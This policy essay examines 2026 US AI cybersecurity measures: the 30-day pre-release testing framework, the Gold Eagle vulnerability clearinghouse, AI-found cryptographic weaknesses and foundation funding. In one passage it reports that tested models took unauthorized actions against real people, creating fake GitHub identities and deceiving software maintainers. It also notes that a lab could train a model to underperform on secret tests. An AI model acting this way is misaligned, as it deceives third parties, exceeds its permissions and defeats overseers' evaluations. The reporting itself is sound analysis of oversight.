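The lab has nine days to repair its safeguard before the partners get the model, which may be enough. The power company has a harder job, because even if testers had found and reported a flaw in its software on 1 February, the vendor and the company would have had only 58 days to write and install a patch before the public release. The PHP patch alone took 71 days. A 90-day window would have opened on 3 December and given them 118 days.

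### How 90 days became 30

PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* reports that an earlier draft of the order had similar wording but allowed 90 days. Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) recounts that on 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. Trump called off the ceremony hours before it was due to start.

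Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks called Trump to argue that a 90-day review would slow American labs in their competition with China, according to Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*. Sacks had stepped down as the president's AI and crypto czar in March. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that they also found allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office, while OpenAI supported the order. PYMNTS reports that Musk publicly disputed that he had pressed the administration to shelve it. A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said Trump "just hates regulation", while Trump himself said he did not want to endanger the US lead over China.

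Musk's lab agreed to testing by CAISI 16 days before the cancelled ceremony. If the reports about his call are right, he probably objected to the length of the review or to a presidential order on the subject, not to testing itself.

The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the window to 30 days but kept the core of the plan, including classified review, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Frazier and Rozenshtein found it striking that a few phone calls could stop an order with no mandatory authority. Companies might oppose a voluntary scheme partly because it could become the basis for stricter oversight, a possibility that Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) raises. The shorter window may have been needed to get labs to participate, and a 90-day window would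 not have improved security if no lab used it.

### Two releases before the framework was ready

While the agencies worked on the framework, officials dealt with new models case by case. In June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its two most powerful models, over concerns that users could get around the models' safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disputed the order but had to take both models offline. About two weeks later the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and agencies, and Fable 5 returned within days, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

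Late that month, ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed and started with about 20 organisations. teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6* reports that Sam Altman accepted extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

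CAISI then tested the model further while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. When reporters described this as a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

That describes the order correctly, but it is hard to say that OpenAI was free to refuse the request. The government had just forced a competitor, Anthropic, to take its best models off the market, and OpenAI had good reason to think it could be next. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the action against Anthropic, so fear may not have been its main reason for agreeing.

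These cases are also the best evidence that government review changes what labs do. OpenAI delayed a wide release by about two weeks, and Anthropic made changes to meet the administration's objections, though it did so under an export control, not a voluntary test. CAISI's findings on GPT-5.6 aren't public, so outsiders can't judge whether the delay prevented any harm.

### The August meeting and the finished framework

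OpenAI and Anthropic complained that the reviews were inconsistent and hoped the framework would make them more predictable, according to the Bloomberg story *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026). The White House announced on 3 August that the agencies had finished the framework on time, and officials went through it with staff from the companies the next day. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies attended, and other accounts add Google.

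Accounts conflict on how much the labs knew about the framework. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that they had not yet seen the details. Both could be true if the text changed after the labs reviewed it.

The White House did not publish the framework, so its contents are known mainly from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) lists the main terms:

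- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but clearly defines neither of those conditions.
- It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.
- During the 30 days, the model sits in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access.
- Officials from several agencies take part in the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing late is more realistic because a lab may change an early version a great deal before launch. But by then the lab may have been using the model internally for months, and an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the summer's attack on Hugging Face.

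Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds. A lab can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so testing before release matters more for open models. The exclusion may have a practical reason, since the open models that worry officials most come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to volunteer. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) found that American developers of open models were unsure whether they could submit them. Some feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models.

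The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan, but the government has published no list of participants. A week later, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the government still had not said which models were likely to be covered or when testing would start. Google gave officials a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before releasing it in July, but the agencies had not yet finished the framework. Neither the government nor the labs appear to have published results from any test under the finished framework.

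### The argument over secrecy

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Campus Technology points out that attackers could use detailed tests of hacking ability to evaluate and improve their own systems. A lab that had seen the tests could also train its model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold.

This reasoning doesn't apply to the rest of the framework, which is not classified. Publishing how a lab applies, how long each step takes and what makes a company a trusted partner would help an attacker very little. It would help labs that were not at the meeting decide whether to take part, and it would show other companies how to qualify for early access. That access matters because a security company that gets a powerful model a month before its competitors has a commercial advantage.

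Critics on both sides of the regulation debate object to the unpublished framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules for AI, said in effect that a rulebook known only to tech companies can't protect the public, according to Nolan. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria or even which companies officials had invited. In September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*), and a coalition of groups from left and right called for its release (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White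 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. As a compromise, it proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centers already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't take money from AI labs. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. Fitting an extra assessor into 30 days would be difficult, but publishing the criteria wouldn't cause any delay.

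### What an opt-in test can establish

Tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous more reliably than they can show that it isn't, because someone with more time or better tools might succeed where the testers failed.

The order's benchmark also measures a model's ability rather than its behavior. In July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations while testing two models' hacking skills, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Nolan, the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and deceived real software maintainers. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the count is weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. But no one could have predicted these actions from a high hacking score alone. US officials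 had already reviewed GPT-5.6, but CAISI published nothing, so the public can't tell whether its testers had seen similar behavior.

A lab can also stop cooperating. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September to let the British institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. A voluntary scheme is least useful when a lab expects a bad result, because the lab then has the most reason to refuse. A lab that takes part can still ignore what the testers tell it, as the lab in the example could on 22 February. The testers could not warn the public if the framework's confidentiality terms forbade it.

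A mandatory scheme would close some of these gaps, but it might get less candor. A law can compel a lab to hand over a model, but it can't easily compel engineers to mention a strange result that no one asked about or to spend weeks in Washington helping testers. Boeing needed the aviation regulator's approval to sell the 737 Max, and it admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about the plane's flight-control software. Still, mandatory approval and voluntary candor can coexist. US aviation also has a confidential system through which pilots report their own mistakes, usually without penalty.

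Speed is a stronger argument for the voluntary route. The agencies produced the framework in 60 days, while Congress has struggled to keep the 2015 Information Sharing Act in force. A mandatory scheme would also need a threshold that companies understand well enough to obey, which is difficult if the threshold is classified. Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models in public view. Even if Congress passed such a law, the agency would need time to hire testers and write rules, and labs would release many models in the meantime.

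Labs have reason to be candid only if they believe officials won't use what they learn against them. Anthropic's experience in June gives labs a reason to doubt this, because the Commerce Department acted on concerns about safeguards, the kind of weakness that testers look for. The framework could reduce that doubt if it limited how agencies may use test results, but a lab that was not at the August meeting cannot check whether it does.

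## A shared clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI

In July 2026 the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to manage handoffs between those who find software flaws and those who fix them. Testing a model before release does not fix the software that people could use the model to attack, and events in April had shown why officials might want a clearinghouse.

### The April response to Mythos

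On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's July post *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company had seen the model find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself in a very wide range of software. One of the flaws had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security.

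Anthropic instead gave the model to partners in its defensive programme, Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations. They could use Mythos to search for flaws in their own code and the open-source code they relied on, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for this work. Restricting access gave defenders a head start, though it was uncertain how long it would last.

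JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the partners Anthropic initially named. On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of other large banks at the Treasury to warn them about Mythos. Those banks could not use the model to search their systems for flaws unless Anthropic agreed to provide it.

ONCD began looking for weak points in critical infrastructure that such models might expose. It had no general power to inspect private companies' networks, so it depended heavily on what the companies chose to tell it.

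These efforts overlapped. A cloud company, a bank and a federal office might all scan the same open-source library with the same model and report the same flaw to the same volunteer maintainer. They might also all assume that someone else was scanning a less famous program that thousands of hospitals use.

### Section 2 of the executive order

Most of section 2 of Executive Order 14409 orders agencies to act. The Department of War and the committee that sets security policy for classified and military systems each had 30 days to make cyber defense of those systems a priority. CISA also had 30 days to issue binding directives for civilian agencies. The federal personnel office had 60 days to expand a program for hiring cybersecurity specialists.

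CISA also had to help organisations outside the federal government get security tools, including access to covered frontier models "where appropriate". The White House's official text lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. These organisations had no realistic chance of a place in the first round of Glasswing.

In Section 2(d), Trump told the Treasury secretary to form the clearinghouse in consultation with the national cyber director and the heads of the NSA and CISA, and "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure". That phrase covers the companies that have the models and the operators that install patches, but it does not mention open-source maintainers or most software vendors, who write the patches.

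The clearinghouse has four main jobs. Suppose a free software library for reading image files contains a flaw, and several companies build it into software for hospital scanners.

The first job is to coordinate and "deconflict" scanning, which means keeping groups from duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If two labs plan to examine the image library next week, the clearinghouse could suggest that one examine a different library. But it shouldn't remove all duplication, because different models can find different flaws in the same code.

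Someone then has to validate each finding by reproducing it. An analyst might run the lab's test file through the library and confirm that the flaw lets an attacker take control of the program. This spares the maintainer some of the false reports that occupied the PHP team over the summer, as long as the analyst knows the code well enough to judge the findings.

The clearinghouse would then rank the flaws. A flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet usually matters more than one that requires physical access to a machine, and a flaw in a hospital scanner may matter more than the same flaw in a photo album. The government may also know things that labs don't. If the NSA knows that foreign hackers are already probing hospital scanners, the government could move the flaw up the list without explaining why. Repeated findings also help with ranking. If two labs find the same flaw within a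 week, an attacker with a similar model can probably find it too, so the clearinghouse should merge the reports but record that there were two.

Once the maintainer has a patch, the clearinghouse helps distribute it. For the image library, it tells the scanner companies that their products contain the flawed code and warns the hospitals that an update is coming. The clearinghouse can't make the maintainer accept a patch or a hospital install one.

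### Members, volume and results

The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July with statements from Bessent, Hegseth, the homeland security secretary and the national cyber director. It credited open-source partners and infrastructure companies with helping to build the system, but named none of them. It said the clearinghouse would use the government's existing authorities and resources.

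Reports come in through a new platform, according to Morris in *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*. The day after the launch, SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not specified who would run it from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part, because the company had promised federal officials early access to some of its threat intelligence.

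The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had "already begun to intake and prioritize" vulnerabilities and to coordinate checks on scans. It did not say how many reports had been received, flaws confirmed or patches installed, so readers cannot judge from the announcement how much work the clearinghouse had done.

Anthropic's backlog of unpatched reports tripled between May and November, but this is only a rough outside check on Gold Eagle. The increase doesn't show that Gold Eagle failed, because Anthropic doesn't separate reports that went through the clearinghouse from those that didn't, and the backlog might have grown even faster without the clearinghouse.

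To judge the clearinghouse itself, an outsider would need to compare the time from report to patch before July with the time now, ideally for flaws of similar severity. The government could publish both figures without revealing anything about a particular flaw.

### Three hundred reports a week

An invented example shows how much sorting can achieve. Suppose labs and security companies send a group of maintainers 300 reports a week, and 40 percent repeat a flaw someone has already reported. The maintainers can write and check 100 patches a week. Assume, pessimistically, that a repeated report takes them as much work as a new one.

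Without a clearinghouse, the backlog grows by 200 reports a week. If the maintainers take reports in the order they arrive, about 40 of the 100 they handle each week are repeats, so they fix only 60 separate flaws.

A clearinghouse that removes the 120 repeats leaves 180 separate reported flaws. The maintainers now fix 100 of them a week instead of 60, with no extra work, but the backlog still grows by 80 a week. If the clearinghouse also finds that 30 of the 180 are false alarms, the backlog grows by 50 a week.

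| What reaches the maintainers each week | Number | Patches | Growth in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Separate flaws only | 180 | 100 | 80 |
| Separate flaws, without false alarms | 150 | 100 | 50 |

Sorting alone would stop the backlog from growing only if two thirds of the original reports were repeats or false alarms. Discovery is also getting cheaper. If the labs doubled their reports to 600 with the same share of repeats, 360 separate flaws would arrive each week, and the backlog would grow by 260 even if every repeat were removed. In the original case, raising repair capacity from 100 patches to 180 would hold the backlog steady even if no false alarms were caught. That would take more paid maintainers, or AI-written patches good enough for maintainers to approve quickly.

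Ranking helps even while the backlog grows. Suppose 20 of the 180 flaws are critical. Maintainers who choose at random would fix about 11 of them in the first week. With an accurate ranking, they would fix all 20 and still have time for 80 others. An imperfect ranking would also help. If the clearinghouse recognised only 15 of the critical flaws, the maintainers would fix those and, by chance, two or three of the other five.

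The best argument for Gold Eagle is that maintainers who have to leave 80 flaws unrepaired each week are much better off if those are the 80 least dangerous. This argument is more modest than the one the White House made.

### Objections to the clearinghouse

The White House promised to receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before". Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts found such promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch or protect first. Their assessment seems about right. An office that ranks flaws well would be useful even if it never wrote a patch, but it will look like a failure if people judge it against the launch announcement.

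A central office can also become a bottleneck. In the example above, suppose Gold Eagle's analysts could check only 150 of the 300 weekly reports. After removing repeats they would pass on 90 flaws, and the maintainers would have spare time while a growing number of reports waited for government review. Something like this happened to NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and other details to published flaws. In February 2024 NIST sharply cut back that work for lack of resources, and thousands of entries piled up.

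Gold Eagle can avoid the worst of this by letting finders report flaws to it and the maintainer at the same time. If its analysts fell behind, maintainers would still hear about the flaws, but without the sorting. AI models could do much of the matching between reports, which is easier than deciding whether a patch is safe. Companies would still have to send the reports, and some have reason to hesitate. A cybersecurity lawyer warned that sending them could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*).

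Secrecy is a harder problem, because the NSA, one of the agencies behind Gold Eagle, also breaks into computers. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* points out that Trump's order does not require anyone to publish the flaws, and warns that the NSA and other agencies would end up controlling them. The NSA has kept flaws for its own use before. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an attack on Windows that, by most accounts, the agency had developed and used for years. Criminals and foreign governments began using it, and the WannaCry attack that followed disrupted hospitals across Britain.

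Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, several government agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the process leans toward secrecy. Its charter covers flaws that the government finds, but it is less clear how officials would treat a flaw that a lab hands to the clearinghouse, or one that the clearinghouse discovers with a lab's model.

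A lab can protect itself against misuse by always reporting flaws to the software's maintainer as well as to Gold Eagle. The NSA can then delay a patch only by persuading the maintainer to wait, and the lab's own disclosure deadline continues to run. This protection does not cover flaws that only the government has found. For those, Gold Eagle could regularly publish how many it had withheld and for how long.

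Even if every official behaves well, a large collection of unpatched flaws would be worth stealing. In 2015 Mozilla disclosed that an intruder had read 185 private bug reports about its software, 53 of which described severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla believed the intruder had used one of the flaws to attack Firefox users. In 2024 hackers got into a CISA system that held security assessments of chemical plants, although the agency found no evidence that they had taken any.

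*US Treasury’s FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident* (Arghire, 2026) reports that FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, took some systems offline after a cyber incident in November. A week later, banking regulators assured House lawmakers that they were "vigilant", after what FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026) describes as the breach of a Treasury system. This is evidence about the department's exposure, not the clearinghouse's, because Gold Eagle may run on entirely different systems.

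Labs already hold large stores of unpatched flaws, and an attacker could steal from any of them. The clearinghouse adds another store, which could contain everyone's findings. It would be safer if it kept only what it needed to match and rank reports, left the working attack code with the finder, and deleted the details after a patch came out. The danger also depends on how quickly flaws are fixed. If the backlog grew by 80 flaws a week, the collection would reach 2,080 in six months.

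Gold Eagle joins several programmes that do related work. The CVE programme gives each publicly known flaw an identifying number, the National Vulnerability Database describes it, and CISA helps finders contact vendors and lists flaws that attackers are using. On 15 July, one day after the launch, CISA and the NSA issued new guidance on vulnerability disclosure with British, Dutch and Japanese bodies, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. A maintainer could now hear about the same flaw from a lab, CISA and the Treasury's new platform.

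Gold Eagle only partly overlaps with the two public catalogues. They mainly deal with flaws after someone has identified them, while Gold Eagle is supposed to influence which software people scan. The simplest arrangement would be for Gold Eagle to hand each confirmed flaw to CISA's disclosure staff, who already deal with vendors. A new office that duplicated their work would worsen CISA's staff shortage if it competed for the same people.

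### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps data private and proves who sent it, so banks, web browsers and software updates all depend on it.

These weaknesses lie in the mathematics of an algorithm, so every correct implementation has them. The maintainer of an image library can correct a programming mistake and the library goes on doing the same job, but here each organisation has to replace the algorithm itself. NIST has already published replacements in its post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers, and the labs report that the new weaknesses do not affect them.

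The labs went first to the US government, "promptly" reporting the weaknesses and consulting officials on what to disclose and when. Their statement does not mention Gold Eagle, whose job under the order concerns software vulnerabilities and patches.

For an ordinary flaw, going to the government first would be a poor choice because it delays the person who can write the patch. But in this case there was no single maintainer to tell, and the government sets many of the standards, protects the most sensitive users and can warn allies in secret. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). At least one company also heard early. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said Cloudflare had received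 a briefing.

The labs withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. Without the dates, outsiders can't work out how long the weaknesses stayed secret. Both labs restricted access to the findings and said they were strengthening safeguards so that their models would not help develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately shortened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use, so the details gave attackers little help, and publishing them let other researchers check the work.

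Officials and companies released the news in pieces:

| Date | Source | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December | ONCD, NSA and CISA together | AI companies have disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in use, with no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| 2 December | NSA alone | Owners of the most sensitive government systems should speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once |
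| 3 December | NIST | It remains confident in its post-quantum standards and will set a faster timetable for retiring older ones |
| 3 December | Britain's cybersecurity agency | The discovery is new and valid, and concerns algorithms in use |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | The discoveries are theirs and pose no immediate threat to the public |

The NSA's separate notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile this with the joint statement, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The two statements may both be accurate. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A military plan that must stay secret until 2040 is therefore at risk from an attack that becomes practical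 in 2032, even if nobody can use that attack on a bank today.

The timing added to the confusion. On 30 November Anthropic published different research, on a theoretical weakness in lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had shared those results with the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing them. When the agencies issued their warning two days after that research came out, without naming an algorithm, many people assumed it referred to the lattice papers. The labs did not publicly rule this out until 5 December. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) calls the process messy and describes increasingly dire speculation online, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

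Experts tried to work out the missing facts. Prince advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most web traffic, were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that common 256-bit elliptic curves can be attacked without a quantum computer. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was "broken", a word that cryptographers use more loosely than the public does. Soghoian collected these accounts and cautioned that they might be wrong. The NSA's guidance does not say that anyone has weakened the algorithms it told operators to remove.

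If Valsorda was right, the government's advice on avoiding the weakness revealed where it was. A software patch also reveals where a flaw is, but it protects anyone who installs it the same day, whereas replacing an algorithm across a large organisation can take years.

The case for withholding the method is strong, because publishing it would help attackers immediately and most defenders only slowly. The case for withholding the names is less clear. With the names, a hospital could decide which systems to replace first, and a company whose systems were unaffected could stop worrying. But AI models have made hints more useful to attackers, since a foreign lab that knew which algorithm had a weakness could have its own model search for it repeatedly. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs", which supports hiding the location but also makes the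 secret less likely to last.

Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew, which outsiders can't determine. If it did, and kept quiet so it could read other people's messages, the public lost years in which to replace the algorithms without rushing. He thinks the Vulnerabilities Equities Process probably doesn't cover mathematical weaknesses, so agencies outside the intelligence world may never have had a say.

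The response produced some coordination. NSA officials, with ONCD and CISA, wrote that the administration was bringing together AI developers, cloud companies, chip makers and infrastructure providers to strengthen their systems. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that on 2 December, the same day as the warning, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle publicly backed the faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight large companies seldom agree on a text within hours, so they probably expected the warning.

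Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to finish replacing their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, a deadline that had been several years away, and to finish critical systems sooner. By comparison, an order that Trump signed in June gives federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 for everything else. But the labs knew what they had found, so they might have moved just as fast without government encouragement.

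Other organisations have to act on much less information. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that security experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) found "a strange tension" in the NSA's notice, because the first of its six steps toward an immediate transition is to inventory the cryptography in use. Many organisations have never done this, and encryption is hard to find because it is built into other products.

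Soghoian worries that organisations will now attempt something like the Year 2000 repairs without the years of planning and testing, and take down important systems. For systems that can't yet run the new algorithms, the NSA's guidance suggests temporarily using larger versions of established ones, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. That gives operators some time to test the replacements, but they have to decide how long to take without knowing what the labs found.

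## What foundations and nonprofit groups contribute

A clearinghouse can tell maintainers which flaws to fix first, but it doesn't pay for the fixes. Companies mostly spend money on their own products, and agencies can spend only what Congress gives them. Foundations and nonprofit groups pay for some of the work that neither covers.

Open-source maintainers give their software away, so most have no sales to pay for a security engineer. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for reported flaws because of a flood of automated submissions, according to Techzine's *Linux Foundation receives $12.5 million for open source security*. Small hospitals and utilities have revenue, but Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that infrastructure organisations have long been short of money,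 staff and time for cyber defense. Independent evaluators need funders other than the labs whose models they test. A foundation can also fund an untried idea within weeks, while an agency may wait more than a year for an appropriation.

Foundations spend little on cybersecurity compared with large companies and the federal government. The Hewlett Foundation, one of the largest donors in the field, spent about $16 million a year on cyber policy from 2014 to 2023. In 2021 Microsoft pledged $20 billion over five years, or about $16 million every day and a half. The Biden administration requested about $13 billion for civilian agencies' cybersecurity in fiscal 2025. Philanthropy can't pay to protect thousands of hospitals, but it can matter a great deal to a project with few paid staff, as it did to PHP in October.

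### The Hewlett Foundation's cyber programme

When the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation started its Cyber Initiative in 2014, few people understood both computer security and public policy. The foundation spent $163.6 million trying to change that, according to Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023). It first gave $15 million each to MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. It later supported think tanks and training for journalists, and gave $5 million to $6 million each to four colleges that serve minority students.

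The Hewlett Foundation funded universities and think tanks roughly to develop outsiders who know enough to challenge the government. Enrolment in cyber programmes rose at the universities it funded, and other universities started their own programmes, although employers' demand for the graduates was still low. The think tanks included the R Street Institute, whose staff in 2026 criticised the White House's unpublished testing framework and the NSA's advice on encryption.

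The evidence that Hewlett caused these changes is weaker. Hewlett commissioned the evaluation from Informing Change, which relied heavily on interviews with the foundation's staff, grantees and fellow funders. Hewlett's *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* concludes that the foundation both created interest in cyber policy and benefited from interest that was already growing. That seems fair, since ransomware would have drawn students and money to the subject anyway.

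Hewlett had always planned to leave and hoped that other donors would take over. At the end, Informing Change expected the university programmes to survive but could not tell whether the think tanks had enough money to do so. Some of the people it interviewed thought Hewlett's large early grants had discouraged other funders, because the field no longer seemed to need their money.

Less than three years later, on 16 July 2026, the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced that it aimed to give $100 million through 2031 for security work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. One of its three priorities is to defend power grids, water systems and hospitals against AI-enabled threats. It also plans to convene people from government, industry and civil society. A company can turn down Hewlett's invitation more easily than one from the White House, though a think tank that depends on Hewlett's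 grants may feel less free to decline.

### Craig Newmark's cyber civil defense

Craig Newmark, the founder of craigslist, has put more of his money into practical help. In April 2022 Craig Newmark Philanthropies pledged more than $50 million for what he calls "cyber civil defense", the idea that ordinary people should help protect the country's networks. He had already awarded about $30 million of it, according to Inside Philanthropy's *A Tech Industry Pioneer Targets Cybersecurity*. Recipients included Girls Who Code and Shadowserver, a nonprofit that scans the internet for vulnerable machines and warns their owners.

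The commitment later grew to $100 million, according to Craig Newmark Philanthropies' *Cybersecurity*. In November 2024, IT Brew's *Craigslist's Craig Newmark pledges an additional $200 million in cybersecurity donations* reported a further $200 million pledge and said that Newmark planned to split an earlier round equally between critical infrastructure and public education. One grantee, the Institute for Security and Technology, gives basic security guidance to organisations it calls "target rich, cyber poor", such as local governments and schools (*IST Announces 2025 Renewed Support*). Consumer Reports received $5 million for work that includes examining the security of AI agents.

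Some of these grants are much easier to evaluate than others. Shadowserver can scan again and count how many owners have repaired their machines. To judge security guidance for schools, someone would have to compare the schools that received it with similar ones that didn't, and follow both for years.

### The pledge announced with Vice President Harris

The White House has also convened foundations. Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London on 1 November 2023 that ten of them had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. They included the Ford, MacArthur and Packard foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) lists five subjects for the money, none of which is cybersecurity: democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, transparency and accountability, and international rules.

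Little of the money seems to have been new. MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* states that the participants were "already investing" more than $200 million in these priorities. Harris's announcement added a network for coordinating future grants and, according to Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*, a promise to meet the next year to review progress. In October 2025 several of the same foundations joined Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million effort that does include security. The network may have helped them work together, but by then AI was a much bigger public issue and they had other reasons to act.

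In 2026 the White House turned mainly to companies. Executive Order 14409's instruction on the clearinghouse does not mention foundations, and no foundation signed the White House accord. Gold Eagle's unnamed open-source partners may include nonprofits. Inviting some of the 2023 foundations would have been awkward anyway. In August 2025 Trump called for the prosecution of George Soros, who founded Open Society.

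### Cash and credits from the labs

Much of the new giving for open-source security comes from the companies whose models find the flaws. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of its projects, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage the money. Alpha-Omega had already made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million, an average of somewhat under $300,000 each. A grant of that size might pay for an audit or for an engineer for a year or two. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, warned in the same announcement that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem and that maintainers needed help sorting reports.

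The labs give far more in credits, which let an organisation use their models without paying, than in cash. In April, Anthropic gave $4 million in cash and up to $100 million in credits as part of Project Glasswing, according to the Linux Foundation. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits the same month, according to its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).

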